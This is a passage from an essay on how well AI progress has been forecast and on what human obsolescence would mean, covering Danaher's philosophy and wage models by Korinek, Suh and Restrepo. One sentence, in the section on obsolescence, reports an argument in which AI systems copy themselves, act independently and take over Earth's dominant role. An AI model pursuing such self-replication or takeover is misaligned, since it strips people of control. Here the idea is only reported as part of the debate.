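The first two figures come from the AI Impacts surveys, as reported by Todd and VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The 60% comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the 20% from Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. LEAP's condition was the easiest for AI to meet, since substantial help was enough.

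AI first solved a Millennium Prize problem on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a version in Lean, that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. A week earlier, OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems. As many as 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. In October OpenAI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and in November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the weaker result a colossal shock and the full proof "several orders of magnitude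 more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a famous problem, but it took less than two. Between the two surveys, the expected date for solving such a problem had moved in the wrong direction, becoming about four years later, even though the expected date for HLMI became five years earlier.

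The surveyed researchers were also wrong about the order of events. In both surveys, the forecast date for solving a famous mathematical problem was later than the date for HLMI. Those dates could be consistent, because machines that surpassed every mathematician might still need years to solve the hardest problems. But AI has now solved two of these problems, while it still can't do many ordinary jobs. If researchers misjudged the relative difficulty of these tasks, their ranking of other milestones is also doubtful, including which occupations they expect machines to take over last.

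LEAP's experts did better, though not well. If their 20% chance by 2030 is spread evenly over the period, they gave about a 5% chance to the first solution arriving by September 2026. Panelists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed his statement. He was right about the problem, Navier–Stokes, and nearly right about the timing, but another company published the solution.

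Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of success by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. In 2025 Schmidt said that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

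Aidan McLau made an even bolder prediction, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36, while a 5% forecast would have received a better score of 0.0025. But these scores don't measure how far off each forecaster's expected date was. McLau was only about nine months too early, while someone who gave 5% might have expected the event in 2054.

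Some of the forecasts may stay open for years. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) requires that AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and directed part of the search (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026), so the Riemann proof probably doesn't count. OpenAI's agents worked with less guidance on Navier–Stokes, but the company cannot rule out that its models had learned from the anonymised data of two mathematicians who had used its products to study closely related problems. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, Metaculus, 2020) is a simpler question. In November 2025, forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, and in hindsight that forecast looks much better than any of the dates.

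### Why the scores differ

Epoch AI's results suggest that forecasters predict benchmarks well, while the tournament's suggest the opposite, mainly because different kinds of people took part. The 2025 survey attracted people who already believed AI was improving very fast, while most superforecasters in 2022 had made their reputations forecasting politics and world events. The survey participants may have been more skilled, or they may have been optimists in a period when optimistic forecasts were more accurate. The survey gives some evidence against the second explanation, because participants who expected HLMI by 2030 scored no better than the rest.

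The length of the forecast also matters. The tournament's participants had to forecast up to three years ahead, years in which ChatGPT and then reasoning models came out. The 2025 survey covered one year, and most of its participants had already seen o3, the main technical surprise of that period.

The studies also measure error in different ways. The tournament's figures are probabilities, so an expert who gave MMLU's actual score a 25% chance was not "75% wrong". Epoch AI compared median forecasts with results, which ignores how sure people were. The AI Futures Project converted everything into speed. The choice of measure can change how accurate a forecast looks. For example, Todd expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and the score reached 94% in September 2026. His forecast was off by three percentage points when measured by score and by more than three years when measured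 by time.

Benchmark scores also can't go above 100%. Once models score close to that, forecasters can't underestimate future scores by much, so later forecasts will look more accurate even if forecasters haven't become any better at predicting.

### Predictions that came too early

Predictions by well-known people have a worse record, and they usually fail by being too early. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a collection of them:

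- Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The verdict is "mostly false", with the warning that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.
- The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. It did not.
- Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The verdict is false in any sense that matters, though a count of lines might give a different answer.
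- One commentator on X predicted that with six more months of improvement the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs. Nothing of the kind happened.
- Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best model reached 37.2%.

A forecaster can miss a date and still understand the technology. Taelin defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he can. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, suggests that AI passed that test within a year of his deadline. But the same AI does not meet most of the stricter definitions of AGI, so his prediction was nearly right about theorem-proving but is of little use for judging AGI as other people understand it.

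More of these deadlines fall at the end of December 2026. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted that by 2026 AI would probably do any job on a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Musk said that if superintelligence did not arrive in 2025, it would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Neither prediction has a realistic chance of coming true, because in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

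The clearest failed forecast about jobs came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks twelve prominent predictions, lists it as wrong. Of the five predictions the ledger had settled by August 2026, only one had come true, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The ledger also lists Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as wrong. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, considers its own statement that AIs would work "more like employees" in 2025 fairly accurate. Both verdicts are defensible, because coding agents were doing real work by then but most employers had none.

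A record of one in five is poor, but it is not a fair measure of AI forecasts in general, because the ledger selects striking predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges that people who make striking claims about the next year tend to be those who expect a lot from it. A forecast that AI will improve a little attracts no attention even if it is right. Marcus correctly predicted in 2025 that no AI system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

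Authors who publish a fixed number of predictions and grade every one have better records. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It doesn't include a confidence level for each forecast, so 48% right could be an excellent result if the predictions were daring or a poor one if they were safe. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for Leopold Aschenbrenner. Of his eight major predictions, three are on track, four are open or too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade, is clearly wrong.

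### Ranges that were too narrow

People on both sides of the debate have been too confident. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the answer. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a major programming contest.

It is too early to know most of the answers, but *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) already shows that the respondents' ranges were too narrow. Each respondent claimed to be 90% sure, and anyone could have guaranteed being right by answering 0% to 100%. Yet at most half of them can be right on the programming question, whatever the result. For example, if half of a group answers 60% to 80% and the other half answers 85% to 99%, no result lies inside both ranges.

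No possible outcome of this question would have made nine in ten of the forecasters right, so their low success rate was not just the result of a surprise that even careful forecasters could have missed. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, both in readers who expected AGI soon and in those who dismissed AI as a fad.

His result also affects how forecasters should use the finding that most people underestimated AI. A forecaster who expected too little progress by 2025 might move every date two years earlier but keep the same narrow range. That range would still be too narrow, and the dates could now be too early, as they were for people who expected AGI in 2025.

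### Test scores and social effects

If forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores, they may also be underestimating its effects on society, but the evidence so far is mixed. Revenue is the best evidence of underestimation, because customers pay for AI that they expect to be useful. Even people with very high expectations of AI predicted only about half of its 2025 revenue. AI also assisted with more work than most forecasters expected.

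Forecasts for the whole economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. In April 2026, economists mostly still doubted that AI had caused the rise in graduate unemployment, but they had begun to take possible future disruption seriously (Chivers, 2026, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*).

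These results are compatible because AI companies are still small compared with the economy. The $100 billion of annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic reached in July is about 0.3% of American GDP, and part of it comes from other countries. Forecasters could be wrong about this revenue by a factor of two without any visible error in their growth forecasts. If revenue keeps multiplying, a mistake of that proportion will become visible in growth forecasts within a few years.

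Epoch AI's author suggests that people predict social effects badly partly because they have so little data to extrapolate from. Benchmark results have a published history, while nobody has kept a comparable record of how AI changes a hospital or an accounting firm. Like METR's tasks, RE-Bench is tidier than real research, which involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model can therefore beat experts on RE-Bench but be unable to replace them.

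The climate results of the 2022 tournament suggest another reason for caution. The forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but they greatly overestimated how fast hydrogen and carbon capture would grow, which depends on somebody paying for large plants and building them. AI's effect on employment depends partly on software that spreads in days and partly on investment, training and law, which take far longer. We can't tell from two climate questions which influence will be stronger, but the results show that forecasters don't underestimate every technology.

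The correct forecasts of little economic change are also weak evidence that the forecasters understand AI's effects, because a person who knew nothing about AI and assumed that growth and employment would continue as before would have done equally well. Forecasts that differ from the status quo are a better test, but few have resolved so far. The tournament's questions about labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of American GDP resolve in 2030.

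## What it would mean for people to be obsolete

Nobody can score a forecast that AI will make people obsolete until the forecaster explains what people would be obsolete for. In debates about AI, "obsolete" can mean anything from losing to a computer at chess to living in a world that no longer needs people. Researchers will, by contrast, be able to score forecasts of labour force participation in 2030, because statisticians already agree on how to measure it.

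Speakers often move between these meanings within one argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found six speakers who reasoned that AI would make people obsolete and succeed them. In their argument, AI first matches human abilities, so people no longer contribute anything unique or necessary. AI systems can then copy themselves and operate independently, and finally they take over the dominant role on Earth. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, because an AI that writes better contracts than any lawyer, for example, may still need people to build its power stations.

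### Obsolete for a purpose

In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* (2022), John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher at the University of Galway, defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used. He argues that one can judge it only against a goal and by comparison. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor well, but newer machines serve most purposes better because they connect to the internet and run current software. "Human computers", people who did arithmetic for scientists and armies, became obsolete in the same way. They calculated as well as ever, but digital computers raised the standard beyond what a person could reach.

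A claim that someone is obsolete is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the purpose, the alternative and who is judging. Suppose the owner of a block of flats replaces the night porter with a keypad. The owner wants to keep strangers out cheaply, and for that purpose the porter is obsolete. He isn't obsolete to a resident who liked having someone downstairs at three in the morning, because a keypad can't provide that. The owner and the resident can disagree about whether the porter is obsolete even if they agree about what the keypad does.

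People can also become obsolete without any machine getting better at their work. Danaher includes people whose abilities decline through illness or age, and people whose society stops wanting what they offer, such as a priest in a country where the Church is losing influence. The economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, the lift operator, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). Another 32 disappeared because demand fell, and five because the technology they used became obsolete, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. Bessen's count leaves out jobs that machines have only partly taken over, which are much more common.

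### Five conditions and four cases

People who talk about human obsolescence may mean any of these conditions:

- Machines do people's work better or more cheaply.
- People have no paid work.
- People earn too little to live on.
- People have no influence over the decisions that govern their lives.
- The systems that run the world could survive without people.

Some familiar cases meet several of these conditions but not others:

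| Condition | Leading chess players | Lift operators | Working horses | Retired people with pensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do the work better | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| No paid work | No | Lost that job | Lost their work | Yes |
| Earn too little to live on | No | Depended on the next job | Yes | Yes, but the pension replaces earnings |
| No influence | No | No | Yes, as before | No |
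| Others can manage without them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess programs now easily beat every living grandmaster and often play moves that people struggle to interpret, according to Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year* (2024). Yet the largest chess website grew from 100 million members in December 2022 to 250 million in early 2026, and Magnus Carlsen won $250,000 at a single event in 2025 (*Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, 2026). Spectators want to see what a person can do, so a stronger machine can't replace the players. Few jobs have this protection, because people don't pay to watch most kinds of work, such as processing insurance claims.

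Lift operators had no such protection, but they kept their jobs long after a machine could do them. The automatic lift dates from 1900, and Fox News reports that Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one. An operator who became a caretaker when the job disappeared was obsolete only as a lift operator. Operators also kept the right to vote, which did not depend on their jobs.

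Retired people have no job, but with a good pension they are not poor. The columnist Ross Douthat made a similar distinction in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), where he suggested to Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, that people may hear "human obsolescence" as "I've lost my job and now I'm poor". Kokotajlo expected people to lose their jobs while the economy boomed, and governments and companies to buy off the protesters with handouts. Most people would then be in the position of pensioners, except that many would be young and might never have worked.

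Horses are the only one of these cases to meet all five conditions. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958, after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Numbers later rose again because people now keep horses mainly for companionship and recreation, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *An Enduring Bond*. EquiManagement's *Horse Industry Statistics Veterinarians Should Know* gives an American total of about 6.7 million horses, from a 2023 survey. A riding horse today may live better than a plough horse did in 1920, but horses had no say in how many were kept, and their survival depended entirely on whether people still wanted them.

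The claim that the world's systems could survive without people means that nobody would have to keep them running. No group of people has ever been in quite that position. Farms could manage without horses, and the economy can mostly manage without the labour of retired people, but both still need people to run them.

### Danaher's four forms

Danaher classifies obsolescence by whether it is real or only believed, and by whether it affects a few activities or nearly all of them:

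| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A person can't match a computer at arithmetic | An employer wrongly assumes that an older applicant can't do a job |
| General | People are no longer useful for anything | A society assumes that old people have nothing to contribute |

There are many historical examples of both narrow forms, and attitudes to old age make the perceived general form plausible. Danaher calls "actual-general" obsolescence "not a coherent concept" in his abstract, and he has two reasons for doubting it.

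People keep inventing new purposes to serve, so machines never take over the last one. People also value some activities for their own sake. A chess player wants to play the game, and a quicker way of producing good moves doesn't satisfy that wish. Similarly, a person who wants to spend time with a friend gains nothing if a machine does it for them.

An endless supply of purposes would not keep people from becoming obsolete if machines could learn each new activity faster than people could. Kokotajlo makes this point about jobs in his interview with Douthat, saying that AGI could also do whatever new work people moved to after losing their old jobs. Danaher's other reason is stronger, but it concerns purposes that people choose for themselves. It gives people something to live for even if nobody else needs them, but it does not mean that anybody else will. The claim that people will become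 useless for every purpose anyone would pay for is coherent, whether or not it comes true.

The body of Danaher's paper is more cautious than its abstract. His chart of the four forms marks the actual-general form as "uncertain", and he accepts that severe illness or injury could leave an individual in that condition. He also concedes that societies built around paid work might adapt too slowly to rapid automation, which could leave some people generally obsolete in practice even though they could find new purposes in principle. This concession matters more for AI policy than the dispute about coherence, because knowing that there are endless things to do in principle is little help to someone whom no institution has a use for.

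### The case for welcoming obsolescence

In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, a short reply to another philosopher, Danaher disputes what most people assume, that being obsolete would be bad. He argues that to be obsolete is to fall short of standards other people have set, and that this threatens the value of a life only if lives get their value from what they produce.

Some standards are not worth meeting. Danaher imagines a fit young man in Nazi Germany, under great pressure to serve the regime's aims, and an older man whom the regime considers useless. The older man is freer to live decently. Danaher also cites the French writer Anne-Thérèse de Lambert, who thought that old age freed women from "the tyranny of opinion", including demands about how they should look. He believes the modern labour market imposes a milder pressure of the same kind, since people must train for careers they may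 not want and show devotion to jobs they may dislike. Even a good standard limits people's freedom if they can't refuse it. He concludes that if a society stopped valuing people for their contribution, it could enjoy what machines produce without regarding human obsolescence as a tragedy.

Danaher tests this with the case of Albert, who trains as a surgeon for twenty years, but a robot outperforms him just as he qualifies. He admits that this is bad for Albert, but blames part of the loss on a culture that taught Albert to look for fulfilment mainly in a career. This reply works better for children who have yet to choose a career than for Albert, who has already trained for twenty years.

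Research on retirement gives Danaher some support. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used survey data from 1984 to 2009 to follow Germans into retirement. People who retired from a job were on average as satisfied with their lives as before. The long-term unemployed became substantially more satisfied when they retired, although their daily routine and income hardly changed. Their gain was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice what newlyweds experience, according to a press summary in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014).

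Hetschko and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in social expectations, because society expects people of working age to have a job but doesn't expect pensioners to. They also cite British research in which the gap in well-being between unemployed and employed people was smaller where regional unemployment was higher. If expectations cause much of the harm of unemployment, people in a society where hardly anyone worked might suffer less than unemployed people do today. But the German pensioners joined a respected group with a secure income, and most people their age had stopped working too. Their experience is much weaker evidence about a 25-year-old who has never had a job and never expects to have one.

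### Purpose and achievement

Hauskeller (2017), in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life*, also thinks a world without jobs could be bearable. He attributes the misery of unemployment to lost income, lost recognition and empty time that people have not learned to fill. If everyone stopped working and nobody became poor, it would be as if humanity had retired. He also points out that people rich enough never to work do not seem to find life less meaningful than others.

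The problem is harder if machines are also better at everything outside work. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which human effort has no practical use. Matthew Hammerton, in his 2024 review of the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes the "shallow redundancy" of losing all jobs from a "deep redundancy" in which even self-improvement needs no effort. Tiny machines could exercise a person's body during sleep, and AI could write new knowledge directly into the brain. People who wanted to be fit and well informed would then not need to exercise or study.

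According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must produce something of value, which would be impossible if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and that AI could set them absorbing challenges. Hauskeller similarly argues that a wonderful book can make life more meaningful for its reader as well as its author. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning. Deep redundancy would require technology far beyond an AI that can do every job, so shallow redundancy is the more relevant problem for forecasts that end in 2034.

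Danaher himself has raised a more immediate objection, in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020). The paper begins with Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion at Go. The AI program AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in March 2016, and he retired in 2019 because he felt that even the best human player was no longer at the top. Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of the result, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort it took and whether they chose to do it. By these criteria, a worker who only carries out a machine's plan may achieve little, even if they help to produce something very valuable.

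Sedol and Carlsen reacted very differently to the same situation. Carlsen was six when Deep Blue won, so throughout his career machines had already beaten the best human player. Sedol had been the best at something no machine could do well, and then lost that position. The comparison supports Danaher's view that expectations matter, since a generation that never expected to surpass machines may not miss doing so. It also suggests that the first people AI overtakes will suffer most, and that a better culture may come too late to help them.

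Mathematicians may now be in a similar position. A mathematician working with AI may help prove a more important theorem than she could have proved alone, but contribute less of the proof. Whether this is a greater or lesser achievement depends on how one weighs the result against her share of the work, and Danaher and Nyholm's criteria do not settle that.

### Dignity and dependence

Danaher's short reply was to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who fears that people will come to see one another as products. *Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) argues that if gene editing improved every year, each year's children would soon be out of date, like last year's telephones. Sparrow argues that obsolescence properly happens to things, because people choose their own ends while things serve ends that people give them. He accepts that a person's skills can become obsolete, but people can often retrain,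 and they remain up to date in other parts of their lives. By this reasoning, a translator who loses work to AI has obsolete skills but is not an obsolete person.

Danaher agrees that it is dehumanising to value people only for their usefulness, but he sees AI as a reason to stop doing so. He also expects competition from machines to cause less bitterness than competition from other people. If a factory closes because nobody wants its product, the workers may support each other, while firing half of them for poor performance would set them against one another. His optimism is plausible if a whole town loses its work at once. But the American payroll data suggest that AI may take work from beginners and leave experienced staff in place, which could divide people much as selective dismissals do.

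The objection about dependence is the most serious, because cultural change can't answer it. Danaher's older man in Nazi Germany is better off only if the regime treats useless people humanely and leaves them alone, which Danaher admits "could be a big if". In an earlier book, *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he also warned that automation could manipulate and dominate people, and turn them into passive recipients of whatever machines provide.

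The education writer Stephen Downes responds to the claim that AI may make people economically useless by arguing that this is bad only if people must be useful to survive. This is right, but somebody has to decide to support people who aren't useful. Pensioners can rely on laws, their votes and younger workers who hope to retire one day. If nobody worked, people would need some other reason to trust that the payments would continue.

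Dependence could also weaken people's ability to object. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that even if an AI could perform every task perfectly once given a goal, people would still need to set goals, ask for reasons, contest decisions and refuse harmful dependence. It therefore distinguishes the claim that tasks and skills are obsolete from the stronger claim that the activities through which people develop are obsolete. A student may never need to write a legal argument again, but writing a few may teach her to notice when an AI's argument is bad.

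Danaher's optimism therefore covers two of the five conditions: that machines do people's work better and that people have no paid work. He assumes that people have enough to live on, whatever they earn. He leaves open whether they keep any influence and what happens if the world's systems no longer need them. His hopes depend on the answers, because a culture that celebrates idleness, though pleasant for people who can vote for their income, does little to protect those who can't.

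### How to recognise each condition

A checkable forecast of obsolescence must say which condition it means and what would count as evidence for it:

| Condition | Evidence that it has arrived | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do the work better | Adding a person to the AI no longer makes the result of a whole job better or cheaper | A high benchmark score |
| No paid work | Employment of people aged 25 to 54 collapses and stays low for years | Lower employment among all adults, which an ageing population also causes |
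| Earn too little to live on | Full-time pay for most workers no longer covers a fixed basket of food, housing and care | A fall in wages' share of national income |
| No influence | Most people oppose major decisions, and no election, court or strike can change them | Officials take advice from AI |
| World's systems could survive without people | Power stations, chip factories and data centres run, repair and replace themselves with no human labour anywhere in the supply chain | One factory without staff |

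Each forecast also needs a place, a date, a threshold and a probability. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists whose forecasts of the American labour force in 2050 came close to this. But employment statistics can't show whether people lost their jobs or no longer wanted them. Researchers could ask people without work whether they would take a job at the going wage.

Researchers should record earnings separately from total income, because pay could collapse while public payments keep everyone comfortable. That outcome would match Kokotajlo's prediction of job losses and handouts, but not a prediction of mass poverty. To test for perceived obsolescence, researchers could ask employers which applicants they believe can do a job, then give all the applicants a trial. If employers still reject older applicants who do well in the trial, those employers are wrong about who is obsolete.

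Influence is harder to measure because people can keep their formal rights after losing the power to use them. If every candidate in an election had to follow the same AI-written budget, turnout could still be counted, but it would not show that voters had no say over the budget. A better measure is how often governments and companies change course when a clear majority objects, which researchers could compare across decades.

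Researchers could gauge how much the world's systems depend on people by counting the hours of human work needed to keep a large data centre running for a year, including the work of miners, lorry drivers, chip makers and the engineers who repair the power lines. If that number fell steadily towards zero, people would be getting closer to becoming obsolete, as horses did. If the hours fell for programmers but stayed level for electricians, AI would still depend on people, even if it were much better than them at mathematics.

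## The argument that human labour will lose its value

Of the conditions that people may mean by obsolescence, economists have most to say about whether people could still earn enough to live on. The argument that they could not has three premises:

- AI and robots will be able to do all the work that anyone would pay for.
- They will do it for less than it costs to keep a person alive.
- Buyers will choose the machines.

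If all three are true, competition will push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive. Suppose a robot can do a day's digging for $5 and a labourer needs $20 a day for food and shelter. Nobody would pay the labourer more than $5, and if machines can also do everything else he might try, he can't earn a living. He might still have a job, so a low unemployment rate would not refute the claim, which is about what work pays.

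### Work that machines cannot do yet

An AI could meet some definitions of AGI and still leave a great deal of work to people. LEAP's definition, for example, excludes physical work, so plumbers, nurses and builders could keep their jobs. However, wages could fall well before robots can do those jobs too.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, models how this could happen. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines take over increasingly complex ones. Automating a task tends to raise wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the work that only people can do. It also tends to lower wages, because the people who used to do the task move into the remaining work and compete with the people already there. Wages rise if investment in buildings and equipment keeps up with automation, but if automation is faster, there are soon too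 many workers for the work that is left.

They simulated four cases, using numbers that illustrate the model and do not forecast anything:

| Case | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks | Collapse after about 3 years |
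| A single burst | Many tasks at once, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI cases, wages collapse before machines can do every task that people can. The argument can therefore hold even if its first premise isn't completely true. If most office work disappeared within a few years, former accountants would look for work as electricians, and electricians' pay would fall. But the model also supports optimists, because wages can rise forever if some tasks always remain for people and automation is slow enough.

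"Collapse" here is also milder than starvation. Wages fall until a worker earns no more than a machine of the same value, which is just over a third of the starting wage with the numbers Korinek and Suh chose. Most American households would find such a cut disastrous, but a third of a typical American wage is still well above subsistence at today's prices. The argument's conclusion follows only if machines are also very cheap.

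### A worked example of comparative advantage

Critics of the claim that machines will undercut people usually reply that people will keep a comparative advantage in something. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than other producers do, even if those other producers are better at making everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or make 10 meals, while a person can write one report or make one meal. The AI is better at both, but it could write ten reports in the time it takes to make a meal, while the person could write only one. Together they produce the most if the AI writes and the person cooks.

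What the person earns depends on the price of an AI-hour:

| | Computing is scarce | Computing is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an AI-hour | $500 | $1 |
| Price of a report | $5 | 1 cent |
| Cost of an AI-made meal | $50 | 10 cents |
| Most a person can earn in an hour of cooking | $50 | 10 cents |
| Most a person can earn in an hour of writing | $5 | 1 cent |

The person has the same comparative advantage in both columns and should cook in both, but earns up to 500 times as much in the first. Comparative advantage makes it worthwhile to trade with the person, but it does not guarantee that the person will earn enough to live on. To earn $20 in an eight-hour day, the person needs $2.50 an hour, so an AI-hour must cost at least $25.

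High prices for computing may not last. If an AI-hour sells for $500 and costs $1 to supply, companies will build data centres until the price comes down. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate another worker, but a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI in minutes. The first column is therefore a reliable forecast only if the supply of chips or electricity stays limited, or if people keep finding valuable new uses for AI-hours as fast as companies add them.

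In the second column, an hour of cooking still buys one meal, because the price of a meal has fallen as much as the cook's wage. The cook is worse off only if something else he needs, such as a room to live in, has not become cheaper too.

### Restrepo's economy in which nobody would miss us

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes a world where AI can do everything and people still earn decent wages. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that the world's computing power keeps growing.

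The argument divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. "Supplementary" work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at the same level while everything else grows.

Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually take part in all bottleneck work. This is consistent with comparative advantage, as the example of the cook shows. As computing power grew, the AI would write more reports while the same people cooked the same number of meals. Meals would become so expensive compared with reports that using some of the AI for cooking would be profitable. From then on, nobody would pay a cook more for a meal than it would cost to have the AI make it.

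The wage of a person who competes with AI then settles at

wage = A × C

where C is the computing power that it takes to replace the person in the most demanding work they can do, and A is what a unit of computing power adds to the economy's output. If replacing a bookkeeper for an hour takes computing power that could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods, the bookkeeper earns $30. People who do supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than their own A × C, since otherwise it would pay to automate their work.

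According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. His paper suggests only that much of today's work may never be automated. The people who do this work would keep their jobs, but only while their pay was too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

In this model A never falls to zero, so wages don't either. But wages stop growing with the economy, and workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero as computing power expands. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. By that measure, the computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, they would need to become 80,000 to 8 million times as powerful, which would take about ten to fourteen years if their power grew tenfold every two years.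 The comparison is crude, since an AI may need much more or much less computing power than a brain for the same job. But it suggests that workers' share of income could stay substantial for some years after AI first becomes able to do everything.

### Whether workers as a group would gain

Restrepo also argues that AGI can't make workers as a group poorer than they were before it. A small group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what people produced before. In a competitive economy they would not accept less than they could earn there, so if nobody sets up such a zone, wages in the economy with AGI must be at least as high.

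The comparison offers limited reassurance because the zone has no computers. Total wages in Restrepo's AGI economy are at least as high as in an economy without computing power, but they could still be lower than today's. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, full automation returns wages to exactly what people would earn without machines. Wages are much higher under partial automation, the stage workers are in as of 2026, because machines make people's remaining tasks more valuable.

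In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same criticism. They doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The zone would also need land, energy and raw materials, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the simple form of the argument fails for this reason, but thinks the problem is limited because AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy.

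Workers may care more about how suddenly their wages change than about the final wage. If a shortage of computing power delays automation, companies will automate each task only when it becomes cheap enough, and wages will change gradually. If computing power is plentiful but AI still can't do certain tasks, companies can automate each of those tasks as soon as AI can do it. A worker's pay then drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that the worker could still do better.

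Automation could also be much slower than the models assume. Thompson and colleagues cite the computer vision research that Acemoglu used for his estimate. It found that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. This is good evidence about systems built for one narrow purpose, but it may not apply to a general AI that a company can use for a new task without further development.

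They also point out that the yearly gain in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% between 1994 and 2004 to 8% between 2008 and 2013. But their own figures show that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. The cost of getting a report from an AI can therefore keep falling quickly even if the price of chips does not.

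The title of Restrepo's paper refers to people no longer being needed, a loss that wages don't measure. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy "we would not be missed". People there could have jobs and comfortable pay and still be obsolete, in the sense that the world's systems would run without them.

### The exchange between Tabarrok and Barnett

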